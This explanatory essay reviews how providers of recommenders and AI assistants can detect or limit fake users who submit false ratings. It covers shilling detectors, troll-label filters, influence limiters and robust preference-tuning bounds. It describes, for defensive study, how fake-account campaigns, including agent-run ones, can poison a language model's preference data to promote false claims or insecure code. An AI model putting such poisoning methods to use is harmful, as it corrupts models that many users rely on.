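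The harm from flagging honest users by mistake depends on what the provider does next. Closing 2,000 honest accounts would anger a lot of customers, but leaving their ratings out of training may do little harm. *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) tested the effect of leaving ratings out on a small set of MovieLens data. Discarding about 3% of honest users raised the recommender's average error from 0.774 to 0.777 stars, which was not statistically significant. The average could still hide a loss for people with unusual tastes, whose honest profiles look most like fakes.

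### Signs of a fake profile

Fake profiles look different from real ones because attackers design them to change recommendations with as few accounts as possible. Williams's detector combined 15 measures of a profile. One of the most useful captures disagreement with other users, and gives more weight to items that few people have rated. For each item in the profile, it calculates

|the account's rating − the item's average rating| / number of ratings the item has

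and then averages the results. If an account gives 5 stars to a film that averages 2 stars from 10 ratings, that film contributes 3/10 = 0.3. The same disagreement about a film with 1,000 ratings contributes only 0.003.

Other measures include how closely a profile resembles its nearest neighbours, since fakes built the same way resemble one another, and whether many profiles seem to focus on the same item. An unusually large number of ratings is another sign of a fake. Timing can also help. An account that rates 100 films in a minute almost certainly belongs to a program, and a sudden run of top ratings for one film suggests a campaign.

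The detector was supervised, meaning it learned from profiles already labelled as real or fake. Williams trained it on half of the data, after adding fakes from 19 simulated attacks, and tested it on the other half. It easily caught profiles from random and bandwagon attacks, even those with little filler, but was worse at catching short profiles from average attacks. It wrongly flagged up to about 3% of honest users. At a 3% error rate, with one fake for every 100 honest users, at most 25% of flagged users would be fake, even if the detector caught every fake.

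Simple disguises, such as adding random noise to the filler ratings or shifting all of an account's filler ratings up or down, cut the detector's recall on short average profiles by more than 37%. The disguised profiles influenced an unprotected recommender nearly as much as the undisguised ones. The detector also missed most of a small attack aimed at fans of one kind of film.

Williams tried monitoring items instead of accounts, flagging any film whose average rating moved outside the normal range for similar films. This method missed small attacks on films that people already liked, because a few more high ratings hardly changed the average.

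### Detectors that need no examples of attacks

Supervised detectors learn from fakes made by researchers, which may not resemble those of real attackers, as *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) points out. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (Mehta, 2007) proposed two statistical methods that need no labelled examples. The best-known detector from this line of work, Mehta and Nejdl's PCA-VarSelect, uses principal component analysis, which finds the few broad patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. Real people differ along broad lines of taste, but fakes generated by the same method vary together and add little to those patterns, so the detector flags the accounts that contribute least.

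Detection that relies on fakes being alike fails when the attacker makes them less alike. In the tests for *SemanticShield*, with fakes equal to 1% of real users, PCA-VarSelect, a detector of this kind, caught 53% of random profiles and 75% of bandwagon profiles on MovieLens. It caught none of the fakes from four newer attacks that use machine learning, and it flagged about 17% of honest users.

SemanticShield itself adds information about the items. It first picks out accounts that closely resemble another account or that favour unpopular items. A small language model then reads the titles and descriptions of everything in each account's history and judges whether a real person would have chosen them. The table gives average results for six attacks on MovieLens, with the precision calculated from the other two figures:

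| Detector | What it examines | Fakes caught | Honest users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | Broad patterns in ratings | 21% | 16.8% | 1% |
| GAGE | Clusters of accounts | 40% | 24.9% | 2% |
| DGA-MFCA | Signs of collusion | 59% | 10.1% | 5% |
| CBS | Suspicion spreading between related accounts | 95% | 1.6% | 37% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Item titles and descriptions | 93% | 0.7% | 56% |
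| SemanticShield | Item titles and descriptions | 100% | 0.07% | 93% |

Recall, the share of fake users caught, can be misleading. CBS caught 57 of the 60 fake users but also flagged about 96 honest ones, while SemanticShield flagged about four honest users.

SemanticShield had trained on fakes from the same six attacks, which helps to explain the near-perfect score. On three datasets, it also caught at least 96% of the fakes from two attacks it had not seen. But none of these attacks was designed to fool a detector that reads titles. An attacker who wants to reach horror fans would fill the fake profiles with horror films anyway, so their histories would make sense.

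Attackers are improving as well. Qiao (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, used a generative model to produce realistic and varied fake users, which removes the similarity among them that many detectors look for. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, had AI agents run the fake accounts as a team. In each round, a coordinating agent decides which accounts promote the target, which behave like ordinary users and which stay idle. It slows the campaign when the ratings seem to have no effect. Nguyen and colleagues report that this attack promoted targets better than earlier ones and made representative detectors less effective.

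The team adapts by checking which recommendations its own accounts receive. Someone attacking ChatGPT would get no such feedback between releases of the model.

### Trolls who mislabel messages

Research on false feedback to chatbots began much later and has used simpler tests. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a benchmark in which simulated users submit messages and label each one as safe or unsafe. A small language model learns from these labels to recognise unsafe text. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls.

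Ju and colleagues compared filters that remove single examples with filters that remove whole accounts. All of them first train a model on part of the data and compare its predictions for the rest with the users' labels. The example filter removes each label that differs from the model's prediction. The account filter removes everything from users whose labels differ from the predictions too often. A combined filter removes the worst users first and then the doubtful labels of everyone else.

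The table shows how often the finished model misjudged a separate set of correctly labelled messages. The last column shows what a perfect filter would achieve:

| What the trolls did | No filter | Example filter | Combined filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Reversed most labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
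| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Labelled mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only unsafe messages and marked them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The error was 4% without trolls and 31% with trolls who reversed labels. The combined filter lowered it to 12%. The account filter alone lowered it only to 23%, partly because it also discarded the fifth of messages that these trolls had labelled correctly.

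The combined filter caught 83% of the examples from label-reversing trolls, but 46% of everything it removed was correctly labelled. Losing that data is worthwhile when half of the users are trolls, but with no trolls, the filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for assistants. The trolls in that row sent only difficult unsafe messages, all marked safe, and no filter did better than leaving the data unfiltered. The account filter removed only troll data, yet the error rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the filters failed because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. Someone who gives false ratings to answers on a subject nobody else rates creates a similar gap, because the provider has no honest ratings to compare them with.

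### Real users of BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues then studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, the chatbot that Shuster and colleagues had opened to adults in the United States. Paid workers judged 527 messages from users. A filter that also considered a user's other messages identified bad messages more accurately than one that judged each message alone. This supports looking at accounts, but the study tested the messages people wrote, not the ratings they gave.

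*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) examined user ratings from about 228,000 chatbot conversations, in which 31% of users left at least one thumbs up or thumbs down. Roughly a quarter of the conversations were adversarial, meaning a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. Paid workers approved of 92% of the answers that users liked in ordinary conversations and 81% of those that users liked in adversarial ones. Many people who were rude to the chatbot or tried to trick it therefore still rated it sincerely. A provider that discarded ratings because of hostile messages would lose a lot of honest feedback and would miss polite attackers.

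Xu and colleagues also removed all the ratings of users who disagreed too often with a model trained on other people's ratings, which raised the accuracy of their reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training the reward model on about 23,000 labels from paid workers instead gave 88.8%, although there were about four times as many user ratings as paid labels. Adding the filtered user ratings to the paid labels raised the accuracy only to 89.2%. These figures measure general quality, and nobody knows how many of the discarded users were malicious.

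### Several ratings of the same message

Filters that compare users with the majority can fail if the trolls are the majority. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a solution from essay marking, where some teachers are stricter than others. Several users rate each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups while estimating how each user tends to label each group. Suppose Ana and Ben usually agree, and Carla nearly always gives the opposite label. Once the analysis has shown that Carla's labels are reversed, her ratings are as informative as theirs.

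The ratings alone can't show whether Carla or the other two are telling the truth. To decide, Ilagan assumed that the larger group of messages is safe, which is reasonable for most chatbots.

In simulations with 50 users, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were trolls, if the trolls consistently reversed the labels. It did poorly when most of the trolls answered at random, because there was little pattern to find. Ilagan compared the method with a majority vote but not with Ju and colleagues' filters.

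The method would be hard to use on an assistant. Each simulated user rated about 20 messages, and each message needed five raters, so a provider would have to show people's private conversations to strangers. The method also assumes that most messages are safe, and no similar assumption holds for preferences. If two groups of users disagree about which vacuum cleaner an assistant should recommend, the provider can't assume that the more common recommendation is the honest one. A careful attacker would also rate most things honestly and lie only about the target, so the attacker's record would look nothing like Carla's.

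### Whether a language model can check the ratings

If a provider can't compare users with each other, it could ask a language model whether each rating is justified, but the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests that this works best on the ratings that least need checking.

In their test on real chats, an AI judge often passed over answers that a user's remark had helped to correct. In a more controlled test, they planted errors in 500 good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial step. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with and without a simulated user's comment. The large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. The small model fixed 77.9% with the comment and 42.7% without it.

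When the judge saw the original answer beside the one with planted errors, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It was less reliable when both versions had been rewritten. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision 81% of the time for the small model but 55% for the large one. It tended to reward improvements in style and overlook the remaining error.

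As the judge, the large model was right 88% of the time about errors it could repair by itself, but 72% of the time about errors it could repair only with a user's help. This helps explain the failures, since the model is worse at judging the errors it needs users to point out.

The controlled test is stronger evidence than the one on real chats, because human annotators largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed a planted error, but only weakly on real chats. Neither test included false ratings, so the study doesn't measure how many fakes a judge would catch. It suggests that even plain ratings are worth keeping. In a smaller test, a comment that said only that the answer was wrong, much like a thumbs down, raised the small model's success rate from 49% to 60%.

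A provider could still use a model to choose which ratings to check, and then test the code or look up the facts in the rated answers instead of relying on the model's output.

### What the provider of an assistant can see

A film recommender may store only the user, the film, the number of stars and the time for each rating. An assistant's provider also has the conversation. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the prompt has to get the model to give a false answer fairly often, so it may look contrived, especially if many accounts send versions of it. But many honest prompts look just as strange, because people also ask assistants for fiction, jokes and hypothetical scenarios. A request for code can look ordinary, and insecure code was the attack that worked best in free text.

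Assistants usually have much less rating data on each account than recommenders do. SafetyMix gave each user about ten examples. Users of Meta AI left hearts on about one message in a thousand, so an average user would have to receive about 10,000 messages to leave ten hearts.

Honest and fake users are hard to tell apart when each account has few ratings. Suppose an honest person disagrees with the provider's model 30% of the time, and the provider flags anyone who disagrees at least 80% of the time. With five ratings per account, about 3% of honest users would be flagged by chance. With twenty ratings, fewer than one in 100,000 would. An attacker who gives one false rating per account leaves no pattern. The test for malicious voters on leaderboards has more information to use, because everyone there votes on the same set of models.

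Looking for groups of fake users is therefore the most promising approach for assistants. The obscure subjects that are easiest to attack are also those where a campaign stands out. If honest users normally rate five answers a week about a small company, 50 false ratings in one week would raise that week's total to 11 times the usual number. Spreading them over ten weeks would only double the weekly total, which a news story about the company could also do. New models appear months apart, which gives an attacker time to do this and the provider time to investigate, if it can still tell which ratings came from the same account.

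A provider that misses the fake users' ratings could still look for their effect on the finished model, but ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding it. In the *SemanticShield* experiments, the attacked MovieLens recommender kept 99% of its normal accuracy, and the language models that Hillel and colleagues poisoned scored almost as well as before on general knowledge. If one question in 100,000 concerns the attacker's subject, a test of 10,000 typical questions has only about a 10% chance of including any. A provider that noticed an unusual run of ratings about a company could do much better by asking the old and new models about that company and comparing their answers.

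## Limiting the influence of fake users who go undetected

A provider can also assume that some fake users will get past its filters, and limit their influence. Researchers have proved such limits for recommenders and, more recently, for preference tuning. Each proof requires the provider to have something extra, such as later evidence of which ratings were right or an upper bound on the number of false ones.

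### The influence limiter

The influence limiter, published in 2007, gives each new account almost no weight and lets it earn more through accurate ratings. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, explain how it protects the predictions for one user, here called Ana:

1. Ben rates a film that Ana hasn't seen, and the recommender records how much his rating changes its prediction for her.
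2. Ana later rates the film herself. The recommender checks whether Ben's rating had moved the prediction towards her rating or away from it.
3. Ben gains credit if his rating reduced the error and loses credit if it increased the error.
4. The recommender scales down the effect of Ben's next rating so that the harm it could do never exceeds his credit.

Every account starts with a credit of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the provider wants to withstand and c is the most harm it will accept, measured as added prediction error over all items. No account can do more harm than the good it has already done plus c/n, so n fake accounts together can do at most c of net harm. This limit holds regardless of the number of honest raters.

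An attacker can still rate a hundred films accurately and then use all the credit earned on one false rating. The accurate ratings will have improved Ana's predictions by nearly as much as the false one worsens them, but that helps little if the hundred films were harmless and the false rating is for a dangerous product.

This protection also loses information from honest users, because their early ratings have little influence. Suppose that errors range from 0 to 1, c is 1 and n is 1,000. In a simplified version of the limiter, an account's weight equals its credit, so a new account has a weight of 0.001. If an honest person's rating would cut the error by 0.1 at full weight, each rating increases that person's credit by about 10%, and the person needs 73 ratings to reach full weight. If the provider wants to withstand a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, the person needs 145 ratings.

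The waiting time grows with the logarithm of n/c, and Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster. In 2008 they proved that every method with the same guarantee must lose information at this rate in the worst case, so a recommender that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would have to ignore everyone. A recommender needs many ratings to distinguish a lucky guesser from someone with good judgement, because an attacker who rates at random will sometimes be right.

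The loss is modest for someone who rates hundreds of films but nearly total for someone who rates ten, whose weight in the example rises only from 0.001 to 0.0026. People with unusual tastes fare better than they would under a filter that removes anomalies, because Ben's credit depends on how well he predicts Ana's ratings, not the majority's. But he has to earn it separately for each user or group, since Resnick and Sami had not found a safe way to combine the evidence. They also measured only a rating's immediate effect and left open how to stop ratings that look harmless at first but distort later predictions.

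### Recommenders that learn from the user they serve

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied which recommenders become harder to mislead as a user rates more products. They proved a limit on the influence of fake profiles for "linear" methods, whose predictions are a mix of those the honest profiles and the fake profiles would each produce alone. The fake profiles aren't labelled, but the user's own ratings are evidence of which kind of data describes the user better. If 10% of profiles are fake, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the honest data. If each of the user's ratings is twice as likely under the honest data, five ratings raise the odds to 288 to 1.

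The limit is

average distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

where r is the share of profiles that are fake and n is now the number of products Ana has rated. Distortion is a statistical measure of how far the fake profiles shift the predictions. Suppose a recommender predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without an attack. If 10% of profiles are fake, it will still be right at least 75% of the time on average, provided that it asks new users to rate 21 products first. More honest data from other people helps only by lowering r.

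Nearest-neighbour methods lack this protection. Van Roy and Yan constructed a case in which half of the profiles were fake and the predictions stayed wrong by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter how many products the user rated. The fake profiles matched the honest ones on everything the user had rated so far, so they remained among the nearest neighbours.

Van Roy and Yan also tested three methods on Netflix ratings, using 4,000 real profiles and up to 4,000 fake ones that promoted half of the 500 films. Distortion stayed within the limit for a linear method and for one that becomes approximately linear with enough data. It far exceeded the limit for the nearest-neighbour method, which was also the least accurate for users with long histories. Robustness therefore didn't reduce accuracy in this test, although Van Roy and Yan didn't consider any of their versions competitive with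 Netflix's own system.

The guarantee covers the average over many products, not each product. A fake profile that matches honest users' ratings on 499 films and gives one a false rating hardly affects the average, and Ana's ratings of the other films can't expose it. An attacker who targets a single product might therefore still succeed.

### Later evidence about an assistant's answers

Van Roy and Yan's method doesn't work for an assistant that gives everyone the same model, because Ana's ratings can't determine which data shapes her answers. The influence limiter could work where later evidence, such as code tests, fact checks or the outcome of a predicted event, shows whether a rating was right. Matters of preference offer no such evidence for an assistant. Ana's rating is enough to show a recommender what she likes, but one person's rating can't settle what an assistant should tell everyone.

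The provider would also have to know how much each rating changed the model. The operator of a recommender can compare its prediction before and after a rating, but a language model learns from many ratings at once, so its provider could only estimate each one's effect.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) presents a related method for a model that answers questions about traffic. Drivers report which of two answers they believe, for example whether a road is congested. The provider tunes the model with DPO on a weighted average of their reports, then later checks the reports against road sensor data and adjusts each driver's weight. Hao and Duan proved that drivers do best by reporting truthfully, and that the total loss, compared with relying on the most accurate driver from the start, grows with the square root of the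 number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only double it. In their experiments on real data, the method did better than existing ones.

They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such sensors. Every driver also starts at full weight, so an attacker could create a thousand fake accounts that count fully until the first check, then replace them. The influence limiter prevents this by starting new accounts with near-zero influence.

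*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check users' feedback in ordinary conversations. The provider shows a user two answers, one from a model it knows to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer that model's answers. This can identify careless users, but an attacker could pass the check by voting sensibly on everything except the target.

### Limits on false labels

Other methods for language models need no later evidence. They limit the effect of false labels, regardless of how many accounts supplied them.

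Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build on their finding that in a simplified version of DPO, reversing a label shifts the training signal by a fixed amount. The size of the shift depends on how much the two answers differ, not on which one won, so the provider can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. One method, Trim-K, discards the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts. A softer version gives them less weight instead.

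For any attack that reverses at most K of N labels, Trim-K keeps the error in the training signal below

loss from discarding honest data + K × (largest remaining shift) / (N − K)

An attacker who avoids the discarded comparisons can keep all K false labels, but each one has less effect. The proof assumes that the model scores answers by adding up weighted features and that its weights stay within a fixed range during training. The provider must also know an upper limit, K, on the number of false labels. If K is too low, the guarantee fails. If it is too high, the provider discards more honest data than necessary.

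The main test used 160,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes and a model with only 384 adjustable numbers. Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. Against the attack that suits the defence best, which reverses the comparisons with the largest shifts, Trim-K cut the difference from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. Against an attack with a specific target, trimming improved on a standard penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point by only 9.3%. With fewer false labels, the defences could do more harm than the attack, so a provider that expects 1% of its ratings to be false has little reason to use them.

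In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, from May 2026, Yang and colleagues calculated how many labels an attacker must reverse to reach a chosen target. In the same simplified DPO, the number is at least

(pull of the honest data away from the target − tolerance) / 2β

The tolerance is how close to the target the attacker needs to get, and β is the setting in the DPO loss. With a pull of 50, a tolerance of zero and a β of 0.1, the attacker needs at least 250 reversals.

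A second result certifies that no attack with K reversals can succeed if

(pull − tolerance)² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

B is the largest shift that one reversal can cause. The number μ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up. If the pull is ten times B and the tolerance is zero, the certificate rules out attacks with up to 99 reversals when μ is 0, but only 27 when μ is 0.1 and 9 when μ is 1. A single pair of nearly identical comparisons pushes μ close to 1, so the certificates are weakest for large, repetitive datasets. The provider also has to guess the attacker's target, and an attacker might be satisfied with moving the model partway. The main experiments tested attack methods, so they don't show how much protection the certificates would give on real data.

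Neither paper limits the number of fake accounts, because one account could supply every false label. Both also assume the attacker reverses existing labels, but fake users add new ones.

### Removing the reward for lying

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what each rater can gain by lying. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. In one of their examples, adapted here to a choice between two answers, Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humour. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If Ana pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes brevity, her score for A falls to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

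Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that one dishonest rater can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Strategyproof methods, under which no rater can gain by lying, can also do badly. With k raters, any such method can do k times worse than the best possible result. This follows from a theorem about voting, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate either lets one voter decide or always chooses between the same two options.

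Their compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median weight for each feature. If four people give humour a weight of 1 and a fifth gives it 100, the average is 20.8 but the median is still 1. Raters can still gain by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks as each person rates more comparisons, falling about tenfold with a hundred times as many.

The method limits the influence of each account, but one person can control many accounts. If six accounts were fake and five honest, the fake ones would control the median. The method also needs each rater to judge a broad set of comparisons assigned in advance, while an assistant's users choose their own questions and rate few answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their guarantees mathematically but do not test them in experiments.

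Taking the median can also discard a minority's preferences. If 40% of people strongly want simpler language and everyone else is indifferent, the median weight on simplicity is zero. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that protects every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes. Its users choose whom they interact with, so such groups can avoid each other, whereas people who share one assistant can't.

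### Practical measures

If a provider capped how many ratings it uses from each account, an attacker would need more accounts to supply the same number of false ratings. The case for caps rests on this reasoning, not on a trial with a real assistant. Most honest users rate too rarely to notice a cap, but it would discard ratings from some of the most helpful ones, such as a speaker of a small language who corrects hundreds of poor answers. Resnick and Sami argue that, for recommenders, a limit that rises as a user builds a good record discards less honest information than a fixed one. An assistant's provider could raise the cap for people whose ratings it can verify.

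A cap works better when accounts cost more, and the high price of phone verification in Japan suggests that identity checks can raise that cost. Van Roy and Yan considered asking users for a credit card number, but thought that on a service without payments this would invade privacy and drive people away. Requiring a card would also exclude people who don't have one and discourage those who ask about an illness or live under a repressive government. A provider could require proof of identity only from people whose ratings it uses in training, but the assistant would then learn mainly from people willing to identify themselves.

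Discarding ratings of answers that the prompt dictated would hinder attackers who can't write answers themselves. The evidence for this is indirect. The attack by Hillel and colleagues depended on prompts that got the model to state the false claim. Discarding these ratings would do less to stop attacks that promote insecure code, because an ordinary request can produce such code. It would also remove honest ratings of translation, editing and fiction, where the prompt legitimately supplies much of the text. People who rely on an assistant to rewrite their words, for instance because of dyslexia, would lose some influence over how well it does so.

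Adding trusted annotators' judgements dilutes every user's rating, false or honest, just as other training signals do. Diluting the honest ratings may reduce average quality only slightly, since Xu and colleagues' reward model was nearly as accurate with paid labels alone as with users' ratings added. But annotators may not know what a small group of users needs, and the choice of annotators can change the verdicts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed annotators who answered inconsistently. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering annotators for reliability can therefore change the values a model learns, though the study doesn't show which verdicts were right.

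Testing an update before release can catch changes that the other measures miss, but only if the provider tests for the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o. A/B tests are a weak safeguard because fake accounts can vote in them too. A more direct test is to train a second model without a suspicious group of ratings and compare the two models' answers on the subject of those ratings. This requires another training run and makes honest users wait longer for improvements. It also shows only that the ratings changed the answers, not whether the change was an improvement. If the ratings came from patients with a rare disease who had all noticed the same mistake, the provider would need someone who knows the disease to recognise that the new answers are better.
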